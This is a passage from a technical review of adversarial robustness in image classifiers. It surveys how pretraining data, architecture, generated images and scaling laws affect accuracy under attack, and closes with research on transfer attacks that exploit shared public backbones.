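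Even on ordinary text, many neurons act at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An attacker therefore has many neurons to influence, even if each one has a clear role.

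More basically, features may not behave like directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task but together steered it towards an unrelated one. If image networks behave similarly, adding up overlaps would not reliably predict how an attack affects them.

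The findings conflict most clearly on what happens when a network is too small to represent every feature separately. In the toy models, unrelated features start to share directions. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an older image network, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller versions instead learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If this holds for whole layers as well as single neurons, limited capacity does not necessarily produce the interference that Gorton and Lewis describe.

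Cammarata also found that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to understand. After changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to understand. Attacking both versions with the same perturbation budget would test whether tangled neurons contribute to fragility. If both versions were equally fragile, the tangled neurons would be an unlikely cause, though features could still interfere elsewhere in the network.

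## Comparisons across many pretrained models

Several teams have run the same tests on dozens of pretrained models and looked for properties that correlate with robustness. Most of these studies do not control for all the other differences between the models, which makes it hard to measure how much training data and backbones each contribute to fragility.

### Forty backbones on six tasks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 backbones with between 5 and 90 million parameters on six small datasets. Five contain photographs of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and the sixth contains satellite images. The researchers adapted each backbone to each task by linear probing for 50 epochs, by full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and by full fine-tuning for 50 epochs. They always used adversarial training at 4/255, with one of two losses. One was the standard loss on attacked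 images. The other, TRADES, is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where x′ is the attacked version of x. The first term rewards correct answers on the original image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the network if its predicted probabilities change under attack, and β sets the balance between the two. With 40 backbones, six datasets, three adaptation methods and two losses, there were 1,440 training configurations.

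The tests used unaltered images, common perturbations such as blur and noise, and AutoAttack under three norms. For each adaptation method, every pairing of a backbone with a loss has 30 accuracies, one for each combination of dataset and test. The sum score adds them up, so its maximum is 30, and dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy. For the Borda score, which comes from voting theory, the 80 pairings are ranked by accuracy on each of the 30 combinations. The first gets 79 points, the second 78 and so on, with some adjustment for ties. It rewards consistency, while a few very high accuracies can raise the sum score.

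| Adaptation method | Best average accuracy | Highest Borda places of robust backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 30.4% | 1st to 8th |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 25.8% | 1st to 4th |
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 66.0% | 9th |

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-Base trained on the task with TRADES ranked first on both scores. It is a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining. Robust backbones did best when the researchers changed them little or not at all, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' results for frozen backbones. With enough adversarial fine-tuning, a network can learn robust features that it did not learn in pretraining.

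The Borda ranking exaggerates this advantage somewhat. After linear probing, an EfficientNet ranked tenth with a sum score of 0.54, roughly the 0.55 expected from random guessing on the six tasks. The model probably gave nearly the same answer to every image. An attacker cannot change such an answer, so the model outranks ordinary backbones whose accuracy under attack is close to zero. By sum score, a robust backbone still came first after linear probing, with 9.13, but three ordinary backbones came next, scoring between 7.9 and 8.2. They could have reached those scores without resisting any attack, because 12 of the 30 accuracies in the sum come from unaltered images and common perturbations.

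The winner and the robust backbones also differed in pretraining data. All five robust backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard set of about 1.2 million images, while the winner was pretrained on ImageNet-21k (which the benchmark calls ImageNet-22k), a set of about 14 million. Comparing backbones of the same architecture partly separates the two influences. The table gives average accuracy over all 30 combinations after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES.

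| Architecture | Ordinary pretraining, ImageNet-1k | Ordinary pretraining, ImageNet-21k | Robust pretraining, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7% | 66.0% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0% | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| ViT-Base | 41.7% | 30.7% | 30.9% |
| ViT-Small | 30.5% | 27.5% | – |
| DeiT-Small | 22.9% | – | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | – | 32.8% |

The larger pretraining dataset added 11 percentage points for ConvNeXt-Base but was associated with a loss of 11 points for ViT-Base. Robust pretraining made almost no difference for ConvNeXt-Base, but DeiT-Small, a small transformer, gained 21 points from it even after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. So the choice of backbone still matters a great deal when the whole network is fine-tuned, but the backbone's own robustness no longer reliably predicts the result.

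Some of these differences may come from tuning. The researchers used the same amount of compute to choose training settings for each configuration, so they could try fewer settings for large models. The tasks also had only 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, and pretraining may matter less when there is plenty of task data.

### Splitting the variance

An analysis of variance could, in principle, estimate how much of the variation in accuracy across such results is associated with the dataset, how much with the backbone, and how much with their interaction, which covers cases where a backbone does unusually well or badly on a particular dataset. The benchmark's published rankings can't be used for this because they combine the six datasets, but the team released the separate accuracies with its code, so others could run the analysis on those.

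Even then, the dataset's share would not measure the effect of dataset bias. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, a small study, is a simple example. The researchers fine-tuned three ImageNet backbones (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2) on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), without adversarial training. They then attacked the models with perturbations of various sizes and reported the highest and lowest accuracy for each kind of attack.

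The dataset accounts for about 90% of the variance in the 12 highest accuracies under PGD, the backbone for 1% and their interaction for 9%. But the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Average accuracy under PGD was 73% on MNIST, which has ten kinds of digit, and 20% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. The models also did far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-100 without an attack. Because of these differences in difficulty, the split would look much the same even if all four datasets were free of bias.

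The backbone's 1% share of variance is equally hard to interpret. All three backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, so the figure cannot include any effect of the choice of pretraining images. Each factor's share also depends on how widely the factors vary in the study, so including a robust backbone would probably have raised the backbone's share considerably.

### Public backbones under small attacks

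Goldblum and colleagues attacked 20 ImageNet classifiers that had no adversarial training, using 20 steps of PGD at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Several share an architecture, so the results allow rough comparisons of pretraining methods and datasets.

| Architecture | Pretraining | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 79.15% | 27.08% | 9.54% |
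| ViT-Base | Labels, ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 23.04% | 6.92% |
| ViT-Base | Self-supervised (MoCoV3), ImageNet-1k | 82.85% | 55.44% | 39.49% |
| ViT-Base | CLIP, about 2 billion captioned images | 85.19% | 47.91% | 28.35% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 83.88% | 55.31% | 37.19% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Labels, ImageNet-21k | 85.87% | 53.78% | 34.05% |

Pretraining ViT-Base with MoCoV3 instead of labels, on the same images, raised its accuracy under attack at 1/255 by 28 points. Switching from ViT-Base to ConvNeXt-Base with the same images and labels gave an equal gain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k improved accuracy on unaltered images but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.5 points for ConvNeXt-Base, 4.0 for ViT-Base and 4.7 for ViT-Small. On these figures, the training objective and architecture matter much more than the number of pretraining images.

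The true gaps may be smaller, because PGD may have missed many adversarial examples, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An accuracy of 39% at 2/255 is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training. The networks' training also differed in more than its objective. For example, the MoCoV3 network needed further training with labels before it could classify ImageNet images. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the public models make a precise like-for-like comparison infeasible.

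*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used AutoAttack and found that, among models without adversarial training, ImageNet-21k pretraining made ConvNeXts and ViTs more robust but Swin transformers less robust. The disagreement with Goldblum and colleagues could come from the attack or from the particular models tested. This disagreement and the mixed results after adversarial fine-tuning suggest that a larger pretraining dataset has no consistent effect on adversarial fragility.

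### From a million images to 22 billion

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered a much wider range of dataset sizes. They tested 36 public models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. They averaged this rate over six kinds of change:

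- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the object

These changes are visible. At the highest setting, the circle pattern supplies about 55% of the colour of every pixel it covers, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of the range of pixel values. The researchers also did not use gradients to tailor any of the changes to a model. The results therefore concern robustness to visible changes rather than adversarial fragility in the strict sense.

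With A as the attack success rate in percent, their two separate fits were

A = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images),

A = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

A tenfold increase in images was thus associated with a fall of about 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4. Over the full range of dataset sizes, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, this amounts to a fall of about 13.5 points (about 4.27 tenfold increases × 3.16 points each). Over the full range of model sizes, from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, the fall is about 29 points.

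Part of the apparent benefit of data actually belongs to model size, because developers usually train larger models on more images. The correlation between the two was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both at once:

A = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(number of training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

In this fit, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a point, and the rate falls by only about 2 points across the entire range of dataset sizes. The two results are consistent if models with ten times the data were typically about 1.6 times as large, because the larger size would account for the other 2.7 points. Zimmerli and colleagues still consider the separate fit useful because in practice nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset. They gave no error bars, so the half-point effect might not differ from zero.

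Models with the same basic architecture suggest a larger benefit from data than the joint fit does.

| Model | Training images | Attack success rate | Fall per tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 413 million → 2 billion | 41.9% → 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on MetaCLIP data | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| BEiTv2-Base | 1.2 million → 14 million | 25.4% → 20.1% | 5.0 points |

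These pairs are not perfectly matched either. For example, the second BEiTv2 model had an extra round of supervised training on ImageNet-21k, so it had more training as well as more images. But the pairs show that the 0.46 is an uncertain estimate of how more data would affect a given model.

The evidence on model size is more consistent. Four DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million images and ranged from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Attack success rates fell from 32.6% for the smallest to 10.3% for the largest, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the overall fit. This trend may not hold for imperceptible attacks. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, size was only weakly related to robustness under AutoAttack unless the models had adversarial training.

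### Curated and uncurated data

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate of all 36, although some others were trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this partly to the careful selection of DINOv2's images and conclude that data quality can matter more than quantity. CLIP models, which are trained on images from the web, mostly did worse than expected from their dataset sizes.

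DINOv2 and CLIP differ in more than curation, though. Only CLIP learns from captions, and the DINOv2 versions tested had a classifier trained on the ImageNet classes. The CLIP models had no such training and instead matched each picture to a short text such as "a photo of a red fox". Any of these differences could affect the result.

The advantage also depended on the kind of change. On paintings, sketches and other artistic versions, the largest DINOv2 model had a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% to 11.0% for the CLIP ViT-L/14 models. Web collections may contain many such pictures, so a less selective dataset may have helped here.

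CLIP models trained on different data allow a closer comparison, and filtering had mixed effects there too. One ViT-L/14 model was trained on 2 billion images that an automatic filter had selected for quality, and another on 400 million images in the MetaCLIP collection. Attacks with faint circles succeeded less often against the first model (15.0%, compared with 23.2% for the second), but attacks with the most opaque circles succeeded more often (87.7%, compared with 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Researchers could test this by restoring such pictures to the dataset and retraining the model.

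The study also compared web-crawled datasets with other datasets. At any given dataset size, the fitted success rate was about 6.6 points higher for the web-crawled group. But the dataset sizes in the two groups hardly overlap, so this comparison depends on extending each fitted line beyond most of its data.

A small experiment in the same study suggests that the content of the training images matters. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 for three epochs with a faint polygon pattern over half of the images. They then tested it on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with a denser and more opaque pattern over the images. Accuracy rose from 26% to 87%, close to the 93% that six human volunteers averaged on a small sample. The improvement carried over to new shapes and arrangements but much less well to new colours. A modest amount of relevant data therefore made a fixed architecture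 much more robust, but mainly to changes similar to those in training.

### The missing comparison

All the large comparisons mainly used models that others had already trained, and the choices made in training such models tend to occur together. In the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, every model trained on more than 142 million images learned from images paired with text. Above that number, the study's fit cannot separate the effect of more images from the effect of learning from text. A regression can correct for model size because the researchers recorded it, but not for an unrecorded difference such as the strength of data augmentation.

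To separate the effects of training data from those of the backbone, researchers would have to train networks for that purpose. They could make biased and balanced versions of one large image collection, equal in size, and pretrain several architectures on each, both with labels and with a self-supervised method. They would then adapt every backbone to biased and balanced versions of the same task and test all the models on the same balanced images, using AutoAttack with the same limit on perturbation size. Three architectures, two pretraining objectives, two pretraining datasets and three random starts would require 36 pretraining runs and produce 72 models for each adaptation method.

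An analysis of variance on those models could estimate the effects of task-data bias, pretraining-data bias, architecture and objective, along with their interactions. The experiment should also vary the adaptation method, which strongly affected the ranking of robust backbones. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) compared seven adaptation methods across 231 models, so an experiment of that size is feasible once the backbones exist.

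No one appears to have published such a comparison, and one likely reason is the compute it would require. Goldblum and colleagues used about 127,000 GPU hours for their whole study, even though they used publicly available pretrained backbones.

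## Trials of more and better training data

More and better training data can make a network much more robust, but the gains so far have depended on adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, the best network adversarially trained without additional images reaches 58.09% robust accuracy. Hundreds of millions of computer-generated images, along with larger networks, have raised the record to 73.71%. Ordinary training gives roughly 0% at that budget, even after unusual efforts to improve the data.

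### Better data with ordinary training

The RobustBench leaderboard includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison, a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 unusually wide layers. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested two ordinary face classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152, that recognised about 95% of faces in unaltered photographs. Under AutoAttack with almost the same limit on the size of the changes, both got all 1,024 test images wrong.

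Pretraining did not protect models against small input changes in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Chen, Liu and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s without labels on three tasks: filling a gap in a picture with the right patch, reordering shuffled patches, and working out how far a picture had been rotated. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on CIFAR-10, every version had 0.00% accuracy under PGD attacks, including those with adversarial pretraining.

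Improving the task data has not been enough to make models robust either. Even models trained on CIFAR-10 images that Tsilivis and colleagues had optimised for robustness showed almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

We would expect such results if fragility comes largely from non-robust features, because those features still predict the labels in more data of the same kind. In the simple model of Schmidt and colleagues, however, averaging enough examples makes the classifier robust without any attacks during training. A direct test would be to train one network twice on the same few hundred million images, once with attacks and once without.

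### Extra images for adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new images, so they can benefit more from additional images. These images don't need labels. For example, the TRADES loss penalizes changes in the network's predictions under attack without using the true label. Researchers can also replace the missing labels with a trained network's guesses, called pseudo-labels.

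*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) was an early success for this approach. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) then combined extra images with larger networks. In 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues) added images from generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in a dataset. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used newer generative models.

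The table gives robust accuracies from RobustBench for the two network designs that most of these papers share.

| Work | Additional images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled real images | 59.53% | – |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | None | – | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | Real images | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | Real images | – | 66.56% |
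| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 20 million (smaller network) or 50 million (larger) generated | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The two WideResNet-70-16 scores in the 2020 paper give the clearest estimate of how much additional data can help. Adding real images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and accuracy on unaltered images from 85.29% to 91.10%. With additional images in both cases, the larger network's robust accuracy was 3.1 points higher than the smaller one's.

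Augmentation seems to have contributed less. Rebuffi and colleagues' best network used CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, and scored 0.7 points higher than the 2020 network of the same design. Augmentation may matter more when images are scarce. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reached 57.81% on a WideResNet-34-10 without additional images, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES method. But a method that changed the training procedure rather than the images had already reached 56.17% on that design.

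The quality of generated images also appears to matter more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images in the two papers from 2021 coincided with gains of 1.9 to 2.7 points. The 2023 network scored another 3.9 points higher with only 20 million images from a newer generator. The papers differ in other training details, so these gains may not come from the images alone.

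Generated images imitate the original dataset, so we expect them to reproduce most of its biases. Their success suggests that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is limited more by a shortage of images than by an unrepresentative sample.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of network size, number of images and image quality in one set of experiments. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once. They trained all the networks adversarially, using ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss.

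To vary image quality, the researchers made images with three types of generator and, for one type, with different numbers of processing steps. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a standard network represents them. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. The seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

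With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, their fitted law is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16,

where L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. A straight line fitted to the results converts this loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

For the largest network and 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%. Ten times as many images would shrink the middle term to 0.064 and add about 3.4 points to the accuracy. A network ten times as large would shrink the first term to 0.035 and add about 1.9 points. Neither change affects the last term, which is by far the largest and falls only if the images improve.

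Image quality matters considerably in this law. The same network and number of images would give about 65% with images of FID 6.79, instead of 71% with images of FID 1.65. Adding images also helps less when they are poorer. Going from 10 million to 100 million adds about 5.7 points at the better quality but only 4.2 at the poorer one.

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula accurately predicted the losses on two sets of images that they had not used to fit it. They had estimated its main constants from 40 training runs on the best images and its two quality exponents from three poorer sets. The formula worked badly for the worst images, so they also developed a more complicated law in which poor quality limits the benefit of more images. That law covered all seven sets and led to similar conclusions.

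According to these laws, the earlier record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, up from the earlier network's 70.69%. They trained their best model, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, on real CIFAR-10 images mixed with 300 million different generated images, some of them used more than once. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

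Further progress by this route would take an enormous amount of computation. An adversarial training step in this study takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because the attack has ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

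### The plateau near 90%

The law also predicts a limit on accuracy. If N and D grow without bound and the images have an FID of 0, only the constant 0.48 remains, which converts to 89.8% accuracy. With images no better than the study's best, the limit would be about 84%.

The exact figure is uncertain because the conversion from loss to accuracy relies on networks that scored far below 90%. The more complicated law leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87%. Both laws describe WideResNets trained with one form of adversarial training, so a different network design or training method could have a different limit.

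Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's record-setting network had misclassified. The three people classified about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

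The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose its label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. In one example, an attack within the 8/255 budget turned a horse into something that looks like a dog. Such a picture isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition, because a person sees a relevant difference. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

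The predicted plateau may match human accuracy so closely partly by coincidence. The three people misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the attacks did not cause all their errors. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people. Images designed to fool people would probably lower human accuracy further, and images designed to fool another network might lower it less. Still, the study shows that part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the benchmark, and better training data could not close that part.

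Robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 generated images on which robust ImageNet networks disagree. For each image, they chose two networks and two classes, such as lion and race car, and adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently chose the first class and the other the second. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

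The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on images designed around them. The average had to be near 50%, because each person's answer had to agree with exactly one of the two networks. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The result concerns how networks divide up images in general rather than their robust accuracy, because these images are not small alterations of photographs.

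### The best scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, which ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same kind of network after training, has a higher score under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack, tailored to the defence, reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

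The gains from data have held up better under such checks. Stronger attacks lowered the scores of the networks from Rebuffi and colleagues and from Gowal and colleagues by at most 0.13 points. By contrast, a defence that added a different kind of layer to one of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 71.28%. When evaluators tested the defended network with attacks generated against the original, its accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original network's score.

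For ImageNet, where the standard budget is 4/255, Bunzel lists a MeanSparse version of a large Swin transformer as the best model on RobustBench, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack might lower this score too. The newest models in the ImageNet ranking date from 2024, and 29 of the 30 ranked models used no additional training data.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a considerably higher score, 71.0%, by using much more data. They trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.3 billion captioned web images. Because these images have no class labels, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, which a frozen, pretrained text encoder turned into numbers.

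To reduce the computation this required, the researchers divided training into two stages. They trained first, and for longer, on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels with one-step attacks, then briefly on 224 × 224 images with three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller transformer on ImageNet, shrinking the images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the second stage lowered it to 39.3%. Much of the network's robustness therefore came from the training schedule as well as from the images.

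The 71.0% was 11.4 points above the previous best, but several things changed at once. The model was about five times as large as its largest predecessors, and the dataset was about a thousand times as large. Singh and colleagues had reached 56.3% without additional images, gaining 2.8 points over earlier large ImageNet models by improving the architecture and training method. The much larger gain from Wang and colleagues suggests that the amount of data matters on ImageNet as well, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the additional images.

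### More images for pretraining

Extra images seem to help less when used only for pretraining. Chen and colleagues built pretraining sets of 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 small photographs from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They pretrained networks adversarially on each set without labels, then trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy under PGD, whole network fine-tuned | Accuracy under PGD, pretrained layers frozen |
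|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 49.64% | 30.00% |
| 50,000 | 49.66% | 30.42% |
| 150,000 | 50.61% | 30.24% |

With five times as many images, robust accuracy rose by about one point after full fine-tuning and hardly changed with frozen layers. This is weak evidence for the steady growth that Chen and colleagues describe, because they tested with PGD, which may overstate robustness by more than the gain they measured. An ensemble of three of their networks scored 54.64% under PGD but only 51.56% under AutoAttack in RobustBench's evaluation.

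Pretraining itself had a larger effect. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used only CIFAR-10 images, a network without pretraining reached 47.22% accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. Networks with ordinary self-supervised pretraining reached 50.42% to 50.95%, and those with adversarial pretraining reached 49.61% to 51.05%. Pretraining added 2.4 to 3.8 points without any new images, and making it adversarial made little difference. Adversarial fine-tuning accounted for almost all the robustness, since ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.00%.

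A range from 30,000 to 150,000 images is too narrow to predict what happens with millions. The comparisons of public backbones cover larger datasets, but the effect of dataset size in those comparisons depended on the architecture. In the closest newer equivalent, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on about a billion images, but they also trained a much larger network.

### Removing unhelpful images

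If data quality matters, a smaller but better dataset might be enough. *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) tried to save computation by training on selected images. Its WideResNet-34-20 has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, the highest on RobustBench for a network trained without additional real or generated images. But a method without filtering reached 57.71% on the same network design, so the advantage is at most modest. A fair estimate would require results from the same training method with and without the filter, which the leaderboard doesn't have.

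Filtering could also remove images that attacks produce during training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the weaker attack used for training can turn an image of a horse into one that people might take for a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse, so adversarial training itself may introduce some wrong labels. They suggest removing these images from training, but their experiments removed them only from the test set.

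DINOv2's strong results with selected images also seem to show that quality matters, but they concerned visible changes. For imperceptible attacks, the best evidence is the scaling law, in which quality means how closely generated images resemble real ones. It does not show whether discarding some of the real images would help.

### Attacks of a different kind

Training on one kind of attack sometimes protects against others. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also beat the previous best results for networks trained this way by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

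Those attacks still make small changes to the same pixels. Robustness carries over less well to other kinds of change, such as the new colours in the overlay experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues. Training data can therefore make a network robust to the kinds of change it covers without making it robust in general.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 is also a poor guide to robustness on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best model Bunzel lists scores only 44.78% at the same 8/255 budget. About a quarter of the models in that ranking used additional data.

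The table below lists the main interventions. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack or a stronger test. When a comparison uses results from different papers, other training details may have contributed to the gain.

| Intervention | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining, Chen and colleagues | 0.00% → 0.00% (PGD) | 0 | Ordinary fine-tuning |
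| Ordinary self-supervised pretraining, Chen and colleagues | 47.22% → 50.42–50.95% (PGD) | 3.2–3.7 | Adversarial fine-tuning |
| Five times as many pretraining images, Chen and colleagues | 49.64% → 50.61% (PGD) | 1.0 | Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Additional real images, *Uncovering the Limits* | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.7 | Adversarial |
| 100 million generated images instead of 1 million, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% → 63.38% | 2.7 | Adversarial |
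| 20 million images from a newer generator instead of 100 million from an older one | 63.38% → 67.31% | 3.9 | Adversarial |
| FID of 1.65 instead of 6.79, law by Bartoldson and colleagues | about 65% → 71% (predicted, PGD) | about 6 | Adversarial, with TRADES |
| More generated images and a larger network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 70.69% → 73.71% | 3.0 | Adversarial, with TRADES |
| Filtered CIFAR-10, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* | 58.09% after filtering | Unknown | Adversarial |
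| 1.3 billion web images and a larger network, Wang and colleagues | 59.6% → 71.0% (ImageNet, 4/255) | 11.4 | Adversarial, in two stages |

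## Attack studies and evidence from deployed systems

Even a model with zero robust accuracy may never cause harm. An attack causes harm only if the attacker can change the input before it reaches the model, the model's answer automatically triggers a decision, and nobody catches the mistake afterwards. Suppose an insurer's software approves payments based on scans that clinics upload. A dishonest clinic could alter a scan slightly so that the software finds a disease and the insurer pays. If a doctor looked at every scan before payment, the attack would probably fail.

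A flaw can do much more damage when many models share it. If a hundred companies build on the same public backbone, one attack may work against all of them. Attack studies vary what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge has the deployed model's weights and can compute its gradients. One with less knowledge has to make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the deployed one. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that most research judges robustness by accuracy on altered test images, and that it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed systems.

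### Attacks that need only the public backbone

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the backbone. The researchers built 352 image classifiers on 21 public backbones, all pretrained without labels. Some had a frozen backbone and a new head, while others had all their weights fine-tuned. The researchers then attacked each classifier through substitutes built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 combinations. The substitutes matched the target's training to different degrees, to simulate attackers who knew different amounts about it.

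Another attack used the backbone alone, with no information about the task, the training data or the head. It changed each image until the backbone's features pointed in a different direction. On average, it succeeded almost as often as a full-knowledge attack and more often than almost all the attacks made on substitute models. In a separate test with one ResNet-50, knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful, on average, as knowing every detail of the target's training but not the target's weights.

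Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone-only attack also beat the gradient-free Square Attack. But they allowed Square Attack only ten queries per image, and they say such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The comparison with full-knowledge attacks is more informative.

Fine-tuning the whole network gave some protection. Attacks made on substitute models worked almost as well as attacks made with full knowledge of the target when the target had a frozen backbone, but much less well when its owner had fine-tuned all the weights. The backbone-only attack remained effective in both cases.

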